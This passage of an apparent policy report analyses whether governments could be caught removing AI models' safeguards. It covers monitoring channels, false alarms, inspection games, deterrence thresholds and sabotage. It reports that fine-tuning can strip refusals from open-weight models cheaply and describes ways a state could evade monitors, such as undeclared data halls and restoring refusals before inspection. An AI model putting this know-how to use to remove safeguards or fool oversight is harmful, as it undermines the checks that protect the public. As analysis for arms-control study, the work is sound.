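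The dispute also shows how much an open policy reveals. Outsiders now have the emails, the ultimatum and the government's four-page justification, so they know which contractual limits the Pentagon wanted to remove. A rival could plan on the assumption that the Pentagon will succeed. But outsiders do not know what the Pentagon's classified models refuse today. It is also hard for them to check whether a use is "lawful", because the government's own lawyers make the first judgment and may make it in secret.

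### When one state controls every channel

The case for detection relied on several channels failing for separate reasons. In the earlier example, chip records, satellites and insiders together had a 58% chance of exposing a project. Now suppose that there is an 80% chance that the state has blinded all three, and that they work as before if it hasn't. The combined chance becomes

P = (1 − 0.8) × 0.58 = 0.116

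or about 12%. Adding layers barely helps. Six channels that would together reach 90% now reach 18%, and no number of them can exceed 20%, because all of them are blind in the other 80% of cases.

The 80% figure is an illustration, and it assumes more than that failures are linked. If chip records exposed 30% of projects, as in that example, all the channels together would expose at least 30%, however closely their failures were linked. To reach 12%, a sceptic must also believe that chip records expose only 6% of projects by a state like this one. The sceptic therefore needs evidence that a government can defeat many channels with the same few measures.

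Different layers of monitoring can fail together, which makes a state harder to catch. Most monitoring plans start with the state declaring where its chips are. If it leaves out a data hall, nobody installs network taps or power sensors there, so one false statement defeats both. A single cover story can also explain several clues. An army that says it is forecasting the weather, for example, has an explanation for its chips, power use and cooling plant.

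Classified use can also shut out a supplier, as it does with Claude Gov. The product includes a monitoring program that scores users' requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the requests or the scores. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before using it, without Anthropic's supervision, and Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery. The government cited the risk that Anthropic would interfere as a reason for excluding the company, but Lin found no evidence that it had the technical means to do so. With so little access, Anthropic could not tell a regulator what the Pentagon does with Claude.

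The evidence from the courts is mixed. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, and said it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgment during a war. According to Steptoe, it later held that judges should resolve legal ambiguities in the government's favour when national security is at stake. But Lin ruled against the president, writing that invoking national security "is not a blank check". Independent judges are a channel the state does not control, though they can rule only on a project that someone brings to court.

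Baker and colleagues designed their six layers with this problem in mind. Both sides would vet the monitoring devices, and one of the layers is foreign intelligence, which the suspected state does not staff or license. This is a good answer where a capable rival is watching, because the state cannot order a foreign service to stop looking, even if it can hide from it. The 80% figure is more plausible for purely domestic oversight, where one government grants the clearances and decides what to classify.

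Nobody has shown how independent the layers would be in practice. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every difficulty they identified, but they worked from published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. They want red teams, meaning people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to test the designs. Those tests should include attempts to defeat several layers at once.

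### Fifty innocent sites

A monitor that detects the project may also accuse many innocent people. Suppose analysts have a list of 5,000 sites with enough power and cooling for a forbidden cluster, and only one of them has one. If their test wrongly flags 1% of the other sites, it would flag about 50 of them. Even with a 90% chance of flagging the real one, fewer than one flagged site in 50 would have the cluster.

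A second test can help a great deal, as long as it makes different mistakes. In the table, both tests have the same accuracy.

| Method | Innocent sites flagged, on average | Chance of flagging the real site | Share of flagged sites that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 50 | 90% | 1.8% |
| Two tests whose errors are independent | 0.5 | 81% | 62% |
| Two tests, the second repeating half of the first one's false alarms | 25 | 81% | 3% |

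The last row shows the problem of linked failures again. A hospital's backup generators might look suspicious from above, and a closer satellite picture would show the same generators. Analysts could instead demand stronger evidence before flagging a site. They would flag fewer innocent sites but be more likely to miss the guilty one.

False alarms matter most when the next step is an accusation. Fifty governments, or one government fifty times, would truthfully deny hiding anything, and the guilty one would issue the same denial. After a few public mistakes, the monitor's allies would want more evidence next time, and a short project might finish before the monitor could collect it.

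The example makes detection look harder than it would be, because it treats all 5,000 sites as equally suspect. Real analysts would start with sites that belong to an army or have received unexplained chips. If inspectors had a right to visit, they could manage 51 visits, and a request for clarification might clear many sites without one. So false alarms are mainly a problem for a monitor who cannot go inside. But the hardest sites to visit are an army's own, which are also the most likely suspects.

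### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments could solve much of this by admitting inspectors, so sceptics need to explain why they would refuse. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit their arms when doing so would save both sides money. They argue that agreements are rare because monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to prove that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state.

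An agreement is possible only if the least information that would satisfy the other side is no more than a state can safely reveal. Otherwise, both sides may sincerely want limits and still fail to agree on them. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the competition between the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. By their count, these arms races account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over the past two centuries.

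The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water shows what can happen when V is too high. American and Soviet negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would need. Each country could detect most of the tests that the treaty did ban with its own instruments. Even the Cuban Missile Crisis, less than a year earlier, had not persuaded the two sides to accept the inspections.

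AI probably increases how much inspectors must see to verify compliance. A satellite can count missile silos without revealing how the missiles work, but counting data centres does not reveal what runs in them. An inspector who wants to know whether a model refuses orders has to test it or learn how its owner trained it. Yet the amount a state can safely reveal about a military model may be very small, since the requests it accepts could reveal to an enemy what the army plans to do. AI's military and civilian uses look alike, and it is widespread in both sectors. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that agreements are hardest to reach for technologies with both features.

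Verification researchers hope to reduce V, for example with the pass-or-fail testing equipment that Baker and colleagues propose. If this worked, states could prove much more while revealing much less, and Coe and Vaynman's argument would be somewhat weaker for AI.

The inspector would still learn where the data centre is and roughly how powerful it is. The host would have to believe that the equipment leaks nothing else, and Friedman warns that each side would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. If the test checks whether the model refuses certain requests, a failing result is itself a military secret.

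An honest government may refuse an inspection because the inspection would expose its defences. A government with a forbidden model can give the same reason, and outsiders will struggle to tell the two apart. A treaty could count every refusal as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but governments with legitimate secrets would then be less willing to sign it.

### Would governments sign Plan A?

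Under Plan A, the United States and China would inspect each other's data centres. Friedman begins with the authors' own odds. Individual authors give the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and their analysis gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures suggest a roughly 2% to 8% chance that governments adopt the plan and that it is still in good shape a decade later. A looser agreement could be more likely.

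Friedman mainly objects that a shared fear does not settle who comes out ahead. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the things Washington would least like to give. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. He thinks Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that requires them to expose their research and limit their army. The American president would also need cooperation from Congress, the courts and private companies. Monitoring that can show whether a state has broken a rule still gives that state no reason to keep accepting the rule as the balance of power changes.

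Under Plan A, each country could destroy the other's AI data centres, but would lose its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that the plan gives plenty of detail about this threat and almost none about how the two governments would settle an argument before carrying it out. In one of the plan's scenes, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree to ban a new training method.

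False alarms would be especially dangerous in such an arrangement. The critic points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, and that each side knows the other has radar. The evidence of a dangerous AI project, by contrast, might be a disputed judgment by a panel of experts. A government considering the deal would have to ask what happens if its rival misreads that evidence, or pretends to.

The critic also doubts that China would feel desperate enough to sign, since its models are perhaps eight months behind America's and it leads in many other industries. Another objection is privacy, because Plan A would let governments tap the data passing through almost all AI data centres. It would reserve some computing for services that keep no record of users' queries, but by the critic's figures the fully protected share could be as small as one part in a million. A government that wanted to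 watch its own population could find the monitoring system more useful than an unrestricted model.

One of the plan's authors replied in the comments. He conceded that China will have less reason to want a deal if it catches up, but said the United States would then have more. He thought even a loosely organised agreement would be better than none, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. He added that Plan A would still work reasonably well with much more computing set aside for private use. These are fair defences of Plan A as a policy, but they do little to show that governments will adopt it, and it cannot detect violations unless they do.

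Friedman does not think cooperation is hopeless. He suggests starting with crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few catastrophic capabilities and limited access to declared civilian clusters, then adding more if these succeed. Governments could plausibly agree to those first steps. But an army that wanted an unrestricted model would probably run it on a military cluster, and inspectors would have access only to civilian ones.

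## The case that imperfect detection still deters

Most passengers buy a ticket even when inspectors check only a few trains, because the fine is much larger than the fare. Some writers on arms control apply the same reasoning to states, arguing that a monitor likely to miss many violations can still deter most of them if states expect a severe enough penalty when caught.

### How likely detection has to be

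Let G be what a state gains from a covert project that nobody discovers. Let L be what it loses, compared with never having started, if others discover the project and act. If the chance of this is p, the state can expect to gain (1 − p) × G − p × L. Complying gains it nothing, so cheating is the worse choice when

p > G / (G + L)

A state that expects to lose four times as much from discovery as it hopes to gain from the project would be deterred by any chance of detection above 20%. For a state that expects to lose only a quarter of what it hopes to gain, the chance has to exceed 80%. In the earlier examples, three independent channels had a 58% chance of exposing a project, which would deter the first state but not the second. The chance fell to about 12% when the state had probably blinded all three, but even that would deter a state that expected to lose eight times what it hoped to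 gain.

The state acts on its own estimate of these numbers, so a monitor can deter by seeming more capable than it is. But a state that wrongly believes its rivals can't see the project will go ahead, whatever their actual chance of catching it.

False alarms raise the chance of detection needed to deter a violation. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (Lippitz and Strait, 1989), written at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studies this problem for a treaty with the Soviet Union. It points out that a state has less reason to comply if its rivals may punish it anyway. Suppose the loss from being caught is four times the gain from an undetected violation, an innocent state has a 10% chance of being falsely accused, and a false accusation does as much harm as a true one. The monitor then needs a 28% chance of catching a real violation instead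 of 20%.

Lippitz and Strait also assume that a state cares little about evidence that leads to no response, so p in their formula is the chance that somebody finds the project and acts on it. They doubt that anyone could work out the exact threshold for a real government, whose values change and whose officials disagree. Their model is more useful for judging whether a new measure makes cheating more or less attractive.

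### Why inspectors draw lots

Most inspectors can't be everywhere, so they have to choose when and where to look. Game theorists have studied this choice since the arms control debates of the 1960s, according to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). The same mathematics applies to auditing and pollution checks.

The mathematician Melvin Dresher devised one of the first of these games. An inspector has a few visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and a violator who can count the visits chooses when to cheat. If the inspector follows a timetable, the violator cheats between visits, so the inspector has to make the visits unpredictable.

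The game is easiest to follow with a single period and a visit that always finds a violation. The inspector prefers to visit only if the state is cheating, and the state prefers to cheat only if no visit is coming. Each side could exploit a predictable choice by the other, so both choose at random. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for how often the inspector should visit. With the payoffs used here, it reduces to G / (G + L), the same threshold as before.

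In this version of the game, a heavier penalty lets the inspector visit less often, but the state cheats as often as before. How often the state cheats depends on how much the inspector loses by making a visit and by missing a violation.

The inspector can do better by announcing the odds of a visit and keeping the dates secret. Suppose the state's threshold is 20% and the inspector commits to a random draw with a 25% chance of a visit each month. The state then does better by complying. The commitment has to be believable, because an inspector who expects to find nothing will be tempted to skip the visit and save the money. To make it believable, von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify. This version is also closer to real inspections, according to *Inspector Leadership*, a textbook chapter on announced strategies, because the people inspected behave legally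 in the vast majority of cases.

Announcing the odds of inspection no longer deters a state once the inspector has no visits left. Suppose the inspector has one visit a year, a violation takes one month, and the loss from being caught is four times the gain from cheating. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should give each of the first eleven months a 1 in 16 chance of a visit and the last month 5 in 16. The state waits for the visit and cheats safely the month after. This works unless the visit comes in the final month, so the state succeeds with a probability of 11/16, or 69%. A separate 25% draw every month avoids this problem because another visit is always possible. It averages three visits a year, but the inspector must be able to fund more in some years.

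Baker and colleagues propose re-running a random sample of declared training, which works in the same way because the state cannot know which false entries will go unchecked. The re-runs cover only declared work, so they would miss an undeclared army data hall.

Deadlines make the inspector's job harder. *Timely inspection and deterrence* considers cases in which an inspector must find illegal activity within a "critical time" to meet the aims of an agreement. With a 25% chance of a visit each month, an inspector has a 97% chance of visiting at least once in a year but only a 44% chance in two months. A project that takes a fortnight may start and finish between two of these monthly chances, leaving no possibility of a visit.

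### Finding only the violations that matter

American arms controllers had a standard, "effective verification", that accepted some undetected cheating. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, explained it in a December 1987 speech that the CIA filed with its *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said verification should reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond, and that this ability would also discourage the other side from attempting one.

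Nitze was defending the INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. He admitted that the Soviets might be able to hide a missile. Only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of guaranteeing that they had not, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that kind of access to its own territory.

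Nitze thought hidden missiles would be of little use because the Soviets could not test them, train troops to operate them or maintain their bases without the Americans noticing. He told a Senate committee that the Soviets could keep a significant secret force "only at great cost and risk", and that it would become steadily less reliable (Belcher, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, 1988). William Colby, a former CIA director, told the same committee that the Soviets could hide several weapons but not an effective force (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

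Opponents questioned the starting count. Senator Jesse Helms said military intelligence estimates allowed for up to 300 more missiles than the 650 the Soviets had declared. Nitze replied that the Soviet figures were, on the whole, within the range of American estimates. If Helms was right, the Soviets could have begun with a hidden force almost half the size of the declared one, and it would have been a serious question whether that was "significant".

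Baker and colleagues apply a similar standard by concentrating on projects that use thousands of chips for months. This standard suits a state that wants to outdo its rivals, because it would need a large cluster and would probably keep expanding it. But a hidden model, unlike a hidden missile, will keep working as well as it did on the first day, even after newer models overtake it. A state can also test it in the building where it is stored.

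Detection also depends on how many copies of the model the state needs to run. A ministry that wants a model to read the messages of 50 million people needs a lot of computing every day, which monitors can look for. A small planning staff that asks the same model a few hundred questions a day needs very little. Effective verification would therefore be a reasonable standard for mass surveillance, but the planning staff could do something militarily significant with a project too small for the regime to detect.

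### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate paid too much attention to the probability of detection (p) and too little to what a violator would lose if caught (L). In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters only a violator who fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. A year later, he asked in *Foreign Affairs* what would happen after detection.

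Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reports that Iklé was pessimistic about the answer. He thought world opinion would do little because people forget quickly. The injured government might value other plans with the violator more than punishing a past violation. Economic and political sanctions would be hard to keep up, and would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones.

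Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. A restorative response only returns both sides to where they would have been without the agreement. It deters poorly because the violator gains if undetected and is no worse off if caught. A punitive response leaves the violator weaker than before, but it requires what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" from the injured state, which has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

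The easiest response to a rival's unrestricted model is to build one too, but that is merely restorative, since the violator would lose only its advantage. A supplier country could hurt the violator more by stopping chip sales. Its own companies would lose a customer, though, and a state that had stockpiled enough chips for its project could wait for the anger to pass.

Conservative critics of the INF Treaty used Iklé's argument against it. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that the Soviets had kept the gains from earlier violations without suffering comparable losses, and that the new treaty contained no penalties either. Heritage opposed much of that period's arms control, but its objection would apply to any AI agreement that specified sensors in detail and left penalties for later.

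Roberts is somewhat more hopeful than Iklé. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling violations, and some treaties made the UN Security Council the last resort. But he found that governments lose interest in violations that don't threaten them. Middle Eastern countries had done little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian countries little about Iraq's weapons. A model that a government uses to watch its own citizens threatens no foreign state directly, so it would be especially hard to build a coalition to punish that government.

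Roberts saw allies' doubts about evidence as a second obstacle. Several American accusations had failed to convince allies, who came to doubt what Washington told them. He added that allies can find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it. Ambiguous evidence about an AI project would make it easy for them to do so.

### The threat of sabotage

A state could also deter a rival by threatening to wreck its project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to disable its project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position, and that it can hold without long treaty negotiations.

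The proposed responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage that makes training go badly, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. Physical attacks come next, followed by a wider conflict or threats against targets unrelated to AI. States cannot currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

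Sabotage is a stronger deterrent than sanctions in one respect. Sanctions leave the violator with its model, while successful sabotage takes away the benefit of having the model and adds to the violator's losses. Sabotage also doesn't depend on a court or a coalition.

But the rival has to know that the project exists and roughly how far it has got. If it attacks too early, it may destroy something harmless, and if it waits too long, the state will already have a finished model and can copy it elsewhere. Satellite images can show a data centre growing, but not that the researchers inside have found a better algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that a rival could get the intelligence it needs. They say that one unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. Scher and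 Thiergart are much less confident about finding hidden sites, except perhaps very large ones, and an army laboratory may be harder to spy on than a company that uses office messaging programs.

Another objection is that sabotage could start a war. The victim may see a cyberattack on a power plant as the start of a larger attack, or may retaliate anyway. If both sides have nuclear weapons, each may doubt that the other would take that risk, and a threat doesn't deter if nobody believes it. Secret sabotage is safer, and Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in how often training runs go wrong by themselves, which gives an attacker cover. But an engineer who blames a bad result on a software bug doesn't learn that continuing is dangerous, so the sabotage doesn't deter further work.

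*Superintelligence Strategy* addresses some of these problems. Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that everyone knows each side is ready to use it and can recognise an attack for what it is. They also want data centres built far from cities, and they want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a site and report only whether it complies. These measures would make mistakes less likely, but they would need much of the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to do without, and the paper itself describes the AI inspectors as speculative.

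MAIM is most plausible when two powers both fear that the other will build something overwhelming. It is a much weaker deterrent to a ministry that fine-tunes a model it already has. Hendrycks and colleagues aim the threat at "destabilizing" projects and want to spare data centres that run everyday services. A state building surveillance software knows that a rival government is unlikely to risk war over it.

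### What secrecy costs

Monitoring can limit a project without ever detecting it. Lippitz and Strait show this with a state that keeps adding weapons until the next one costs more than it is worth. To hide from satellites, the state might spread its factories over a wide area, which makes each forbidden weapon more expensive, so it builds fewer. If inspectors can also visit suspicious sites, hiding becomes even more expensive, and the state may stop at the treaty limit.

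If hiding the project costs C whether or not anyone finds it, the threshold becomes

p > (G − C) / (G + L)

If the loss from discovery is a quarter of the gain, the monitor needs an 80% chance of detecting the project to deter the state. If keeping the project secret also uses up half the gain, the monitor needs only a 40% chance. If the burden of secrecy exceeds the gain, the state has no reason to start, even when monitoring is weak.

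Much of the difficulty of hiding a large AI project lies in staffing it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Protecting a project against a superpower's spies would mean removing these people and moving the rest to an isolated place, which they think would take years and drive talent abroad. Their argument is about preventing theft, but a state hiding a project from foreign intelligence would face the same choice between tight security and keeping its researchers.

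Secrecy also slows a project, and a longer project is more likely to be caught. At the 10% yearly chance of discovery used earlier, stretching a project from one year to three raises the total risk from 10% to 27%. If the state will accept a risk of no more than 20%, that delay is enough to deter it. The state can cut the yearly risk by using fewer people, but the work will then probably take even longer.

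These costs depend on scale. An army already has guarded buildings, engineers with security clearances and a budget that few people may read, so it pays only for what the AI project adds. That extra cost could be enormous if the army trains a leading model from scratch, but close to nothing if it alters a model it already runs, in which case the formula goes back to the original threshold.

### Where deterrence is weakest

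The table begins with a loss four times the gain and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| The loss is four times the gain | 20% |
| The state can deny or undo half of what monitors find before anyone acts | 40% |
| The penalty comes five years later, and the leader cares 30% less about it for each year of delay | 60% |
| The prize is worth ten times as much, with the same penalty | 71% |
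| Only one discovery in four leads to a penalty | 80% |

The problems can also combine. If the prize is ten times as large and only one discovery in four leads to a penalty, the monitor would need a 286% chance of detection, so no improvement in satellites or sensors could deter that state. Its rivals would have to make punishment more certain or more severe, or make the prize less valuable.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the hope of a lasting lead in AI could persuade officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology. Officials willing to take that risk are unlikely to stop because of trade sanctions. MAIM assumes that leaders are rational, but even a rational leader may gamble if he believes the lead will make his country untouchable.

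The formula treats a state as one person who receives both the gain and the loss. But a ruler who uses an obedient model to find and silence his opponents may get most of the benefit, while the public suffers from the sanctions. A minister who expects to be out of office in two years may leave the penalty to a successor. A threat to the leader's own position or money could work better than a larger threat to the country, though it is harder to carry out.

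The strongest states are both the hardest to punish and the most able to build advanced AI. The United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions against them, and a quarrel with either would hurt its trading partners. Neither is bound by a treaty against unrestricted models, so if discovered, they would face little more than embarrassment and whatever their rivals chose to do. The Pentagon openly demanded models without usage restrictions, which suggests that fear of discovery did not hold it back.

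A state can also dispute what the discovery means. Roberts notes that the biological weapons treaty permits defensive work but forbids offensive work, and that the line between them is murky. A government caught with an unrestricted model could similarly say it was studying how an enemy might misuse one, and for some governments that would be true. A government could also restore the model's refusals before inspectors arrived, so that they found only an ordinary model.

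By then the state may already have what it wanted. Most inspection games assume that the inspector moves first or that both sides move at the same time. Leshem's *Commitment versus Flexibility* also considers an offender who breaks the rule openly and irreversibly before the enforcer decides how to respond. If a ministry has already used its model to identify 10,000 dissidents, it will still have their names after the model is deleted. Other governments then have to decide whether punishment is still worth the harm to themselves, and the ministry may have predicted their decision before it began.

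Rival states could try to remove the choice of whether to punish by agreeing on penalties in advance. For example, a chip supplier might automatically stop deliveries to any state that refused an inspection. A state could then no longer count on its rivals backing down, but the rule would also cut off an honest government that refused because the inspectors had picked the wrong building.

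## How large a trace removing safeguards leaves

The less work a project takes, the less there is for other governments to detect. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements deal with projects that use thousands of chips for months. A state that already has a capable model can remove its safeguards with far fewer chips and in far less time. Even when developers have tried to make safeguards hard to remove, someone with the model's weights may need only minutes and tens of dollars to remove them, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

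### What the proposals leave out

Baker and colleagues suggest that governments might even find it practical to check only projects with hundreds of thousands of chips. One reason to leave out small projects is to avoid intrusion. Another is that inspectors rely on random samples and approximate measurements, so a small violation can be hard to tell from statistical noise.

Baker and colleagues' methods could verify that 90% of a large model's training data complies with a rule, but not necessarily that all of it does, because a developer could break the rule using very little computing. Models learn to refuse requests mostly through fine-tuning, which usually takes a small part of the total computing, so compliance with a rule about refusals would be hard to verify for the same reason. Baker and colleagues also note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

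Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training, partly because the size of a training run is sometimes a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. They accept that agreements may later have to cover fine-tuning and everyday use too.

The main exception is MIRI's draft treaty, which limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) tightened the definition of a cluster so that it also counts memory. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model across scattered sites and requires five times as many sites.

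MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and argues that the violator could not be sure every technician would keep it secret. This is a good argument about training a leading model, but it depends on the operation being large. A state can fine-tune a model in one room with a few trusted engineers.

### A thousand chips for a week

Suppose a ministry fine-tunes a model it already holds on 1,000 H100s for a week. This is a generous allowance, which leaves room to adapt the model to the ministry's own documents as well as change what it refuses. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is about 40% of the peak speed in MIRI's treaty, which is half the peak used earlier because chips work more slowly on more precise numbers. The total is

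4 × 10^14 × 1,000 × 604,800 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The table compares this with a modest example of the projects Baker and colleagues cover, which use thousands of chips for several months, and with Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known. The electricity figures for the first two rows assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of server and cooling power. The figure for Grok 4 is calculated from Epoch's estimate of its training emissions.

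| Project | Operations (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's total | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for a week | 2.4 × 10^23 | 0.05% | 235 MWh |
| 3,000 chips for 90 days | 9.3 × 10^24 | 1.9% | 9,100 MWh |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 100% | About 310,000 MWh |

The ministry's job is about a fortieth the size of the smallest project that Baker and colleagues would include. It would cost $336,000 at $2 per chip-hour, a price they use in one of their estimates. It would still exceed MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. But $50 buys only 25 chip-hours at that price, so a job costing tens of dollars would fall far below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI would start monitoring.

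The job draws about 1.4 megawatts while it runs. Epoch's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, puts the largest operational site, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, nearly 700 times as much. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI data centres are easier to find because they often have their own substations or stand next to power plants. An army base with an existing computer hall could probably supply 1.4 megawatts without building anything noticeable in satellite images.

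Even inspectors with sensors at the site may not be able to measure accurately enough. The smallest margin that Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated is about 590 chips in a data centre of 10,000, and the ministry could finish its whole job on that many chips in 12 days.

The Grok 4 figure shows how little outsiders can measure from a distance. Epoch AI bases it largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, and warns of significant uncertainty. Unlike xAI, which wanted people to know about its model, a ministry would publish nothing. A foreign intelligence service might have better sources than Epoch, however.

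### Four weeks instead of a year

A short job also gives monitors less time. If a project has a 10% chance of discovery each year, its chance over four weeks is

1 − 0.9^(4/52) ≈ 0.8%

Four weeks allows one week for computing and three for preparation and testing. The 10% weekly detection rate is an assumption, and it is probably too high here, because a small job should be harder to find than a large one.

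A state that wants to keep up will repeat the work whenever a better model appears. Doing this four times a year for five years would add up to 80 weeks of exposure and about a 15% chance of discovery. By then, though, the state would have been using unrestricted models for most of the five years.

Baker and colleagues suggest that states might submit reports every few days instead of every few months, at a cost that rises roughly in proportion. This would help monitors detect a job that runs on declared chips and is large enough to show up, but not one in an undeclared computer hall.

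### Safeguards meant to resist removal

Developers could try to make the state do more work by building safeguards that survive further training. So far, leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked best. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's pre-training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says this made the model over ten times more resistant to learning the material later than safeguards added after pre-training did.

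Methods that try to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge have done much worse. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that when other researchers attacked the best of these methods, the safeguards lasted only several hundred steps of further training. A step is one round of adjustments to the model's weights, and even thousands of steps may take only minutes.

OpenAI has reported a more encouraging result. It used some of these techniques in gpt-oss, its open-weight models released in August 2025, whose weights anyone can download. It then retrained the models for harmful purposes, and they did not reach the company's thresholds for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The test measured capability, so it does not show that the models' refusals survived. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, no developer of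 another leading open-weight model is known to have reported such a test before release.

Assessments of safeguards for open-weight models changed little in a year. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called these protections "immature". In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that the available safeguards typically fail when tested against the full range of possible changes to a model.

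Better filtering of training data could still make a difference to some projects. If a state wants help with a biological weapon and has only a downloaded model that never learned the subject, it has to find the data and teach the model itself. That takes specialists and time, and may leave more evidence to detect. But a ministry that wants to sort its citizens' messages by political opinion needs a model that reads well, and a developer can hardly remove that general ability by filtering. A state that trains its own model also decides what data to leave out.

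### Getting a capable model

The example assumed that the ministry already had a model. If it has to build one, it may leave a larger trace than the final training run alone would. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing power for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably more for the whole development, including experiments. It also estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and projected about $9 billion for 2025. A state starting from nothing could copy published methods and spend far less, but it would still need to go through trial and error, during which others might notice its chips, spending and staff.

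Open-weight models let a state skip most of this. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's overall capability index. The average difference in scores is similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in cyber capabilities is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The *Singapore Consensus* gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. The true lag may be longer if developers train their models to do well on public tests.

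Four months might matter a great deal to a state racing for the lead, but it would hardly matter to a ministry that wants to draft propaganda or search intercepted messages, because last spring's best model can do both.

Downloading an open model has drawbacks for an army, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that anyone who builds on an open model inherits its flaws, including weaknesses an attacker could exploit. It also describes Chinese companies as particularly important suppliers of open-weight models. Some governments will not want a rival's model in their command systems and may pay to train their own, which would give monitors more to look for. Others could ask a trusted domestic company for its weights.

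### Running the model

Running a finished model also takes chips, and a large government could use it a lot. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one of their cost estimates, Baker and colleagues use a model with 70 billion weights and count about two operations per weight for each token. The table applies these figures to three uses, with the same useful speed per chip as before.

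| Use | Assumed text per day | Chips needed, 70 billion weights | Chips needed, 700 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planning staff asks 300 questions | 3 million tokens | Less than one | Less than one |
| A million officials and soldiers use it as an assistant | 100 billion tokens | About 400 | About 4,000 |
| A ministry reads the messages of 50 million people | 250 billion tokens | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |

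These are rough figures. A real assistant might need several times as many chips, because chips are less efficient at writing answers than at reading and officials do most of their work by day. The planning staff would also need enough chips to hold the model in memory, perhaps a few servers. Models that use only some of their weights for each token would need fewer chips.

The larger model would bring both mass uses within the range that Baker and colleagues cover. Ten thousand chips would draw about 14 megawatts, ten times as much as the fine-tuning job, and they would run every day for as long as the surveillance continued. If the chance of discovery were 10% a year, the ministry would have a 41% chance of being discovered within five years. The argument that a state would probably be caught is much stronger for these mass uses than for the original fine-tuning.

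Even so, 14 megawatts is only about 1.5% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Governments also use the same kinds of chips to run ordinary AI systems that answer letters and translate documents, so outsiders who found the data centre would still have to learn what the model was doing there.

Scher and Thiergart say many policy goals require monitoring every copy of a deployed model, and they call this difficult because inspectors would have to know about all of the model's use. They suggest keeping the weights inside one data centre with strong security and monitoring that data centre closely. Like encrypting the weights, this comes too late for a model that the public can already download.

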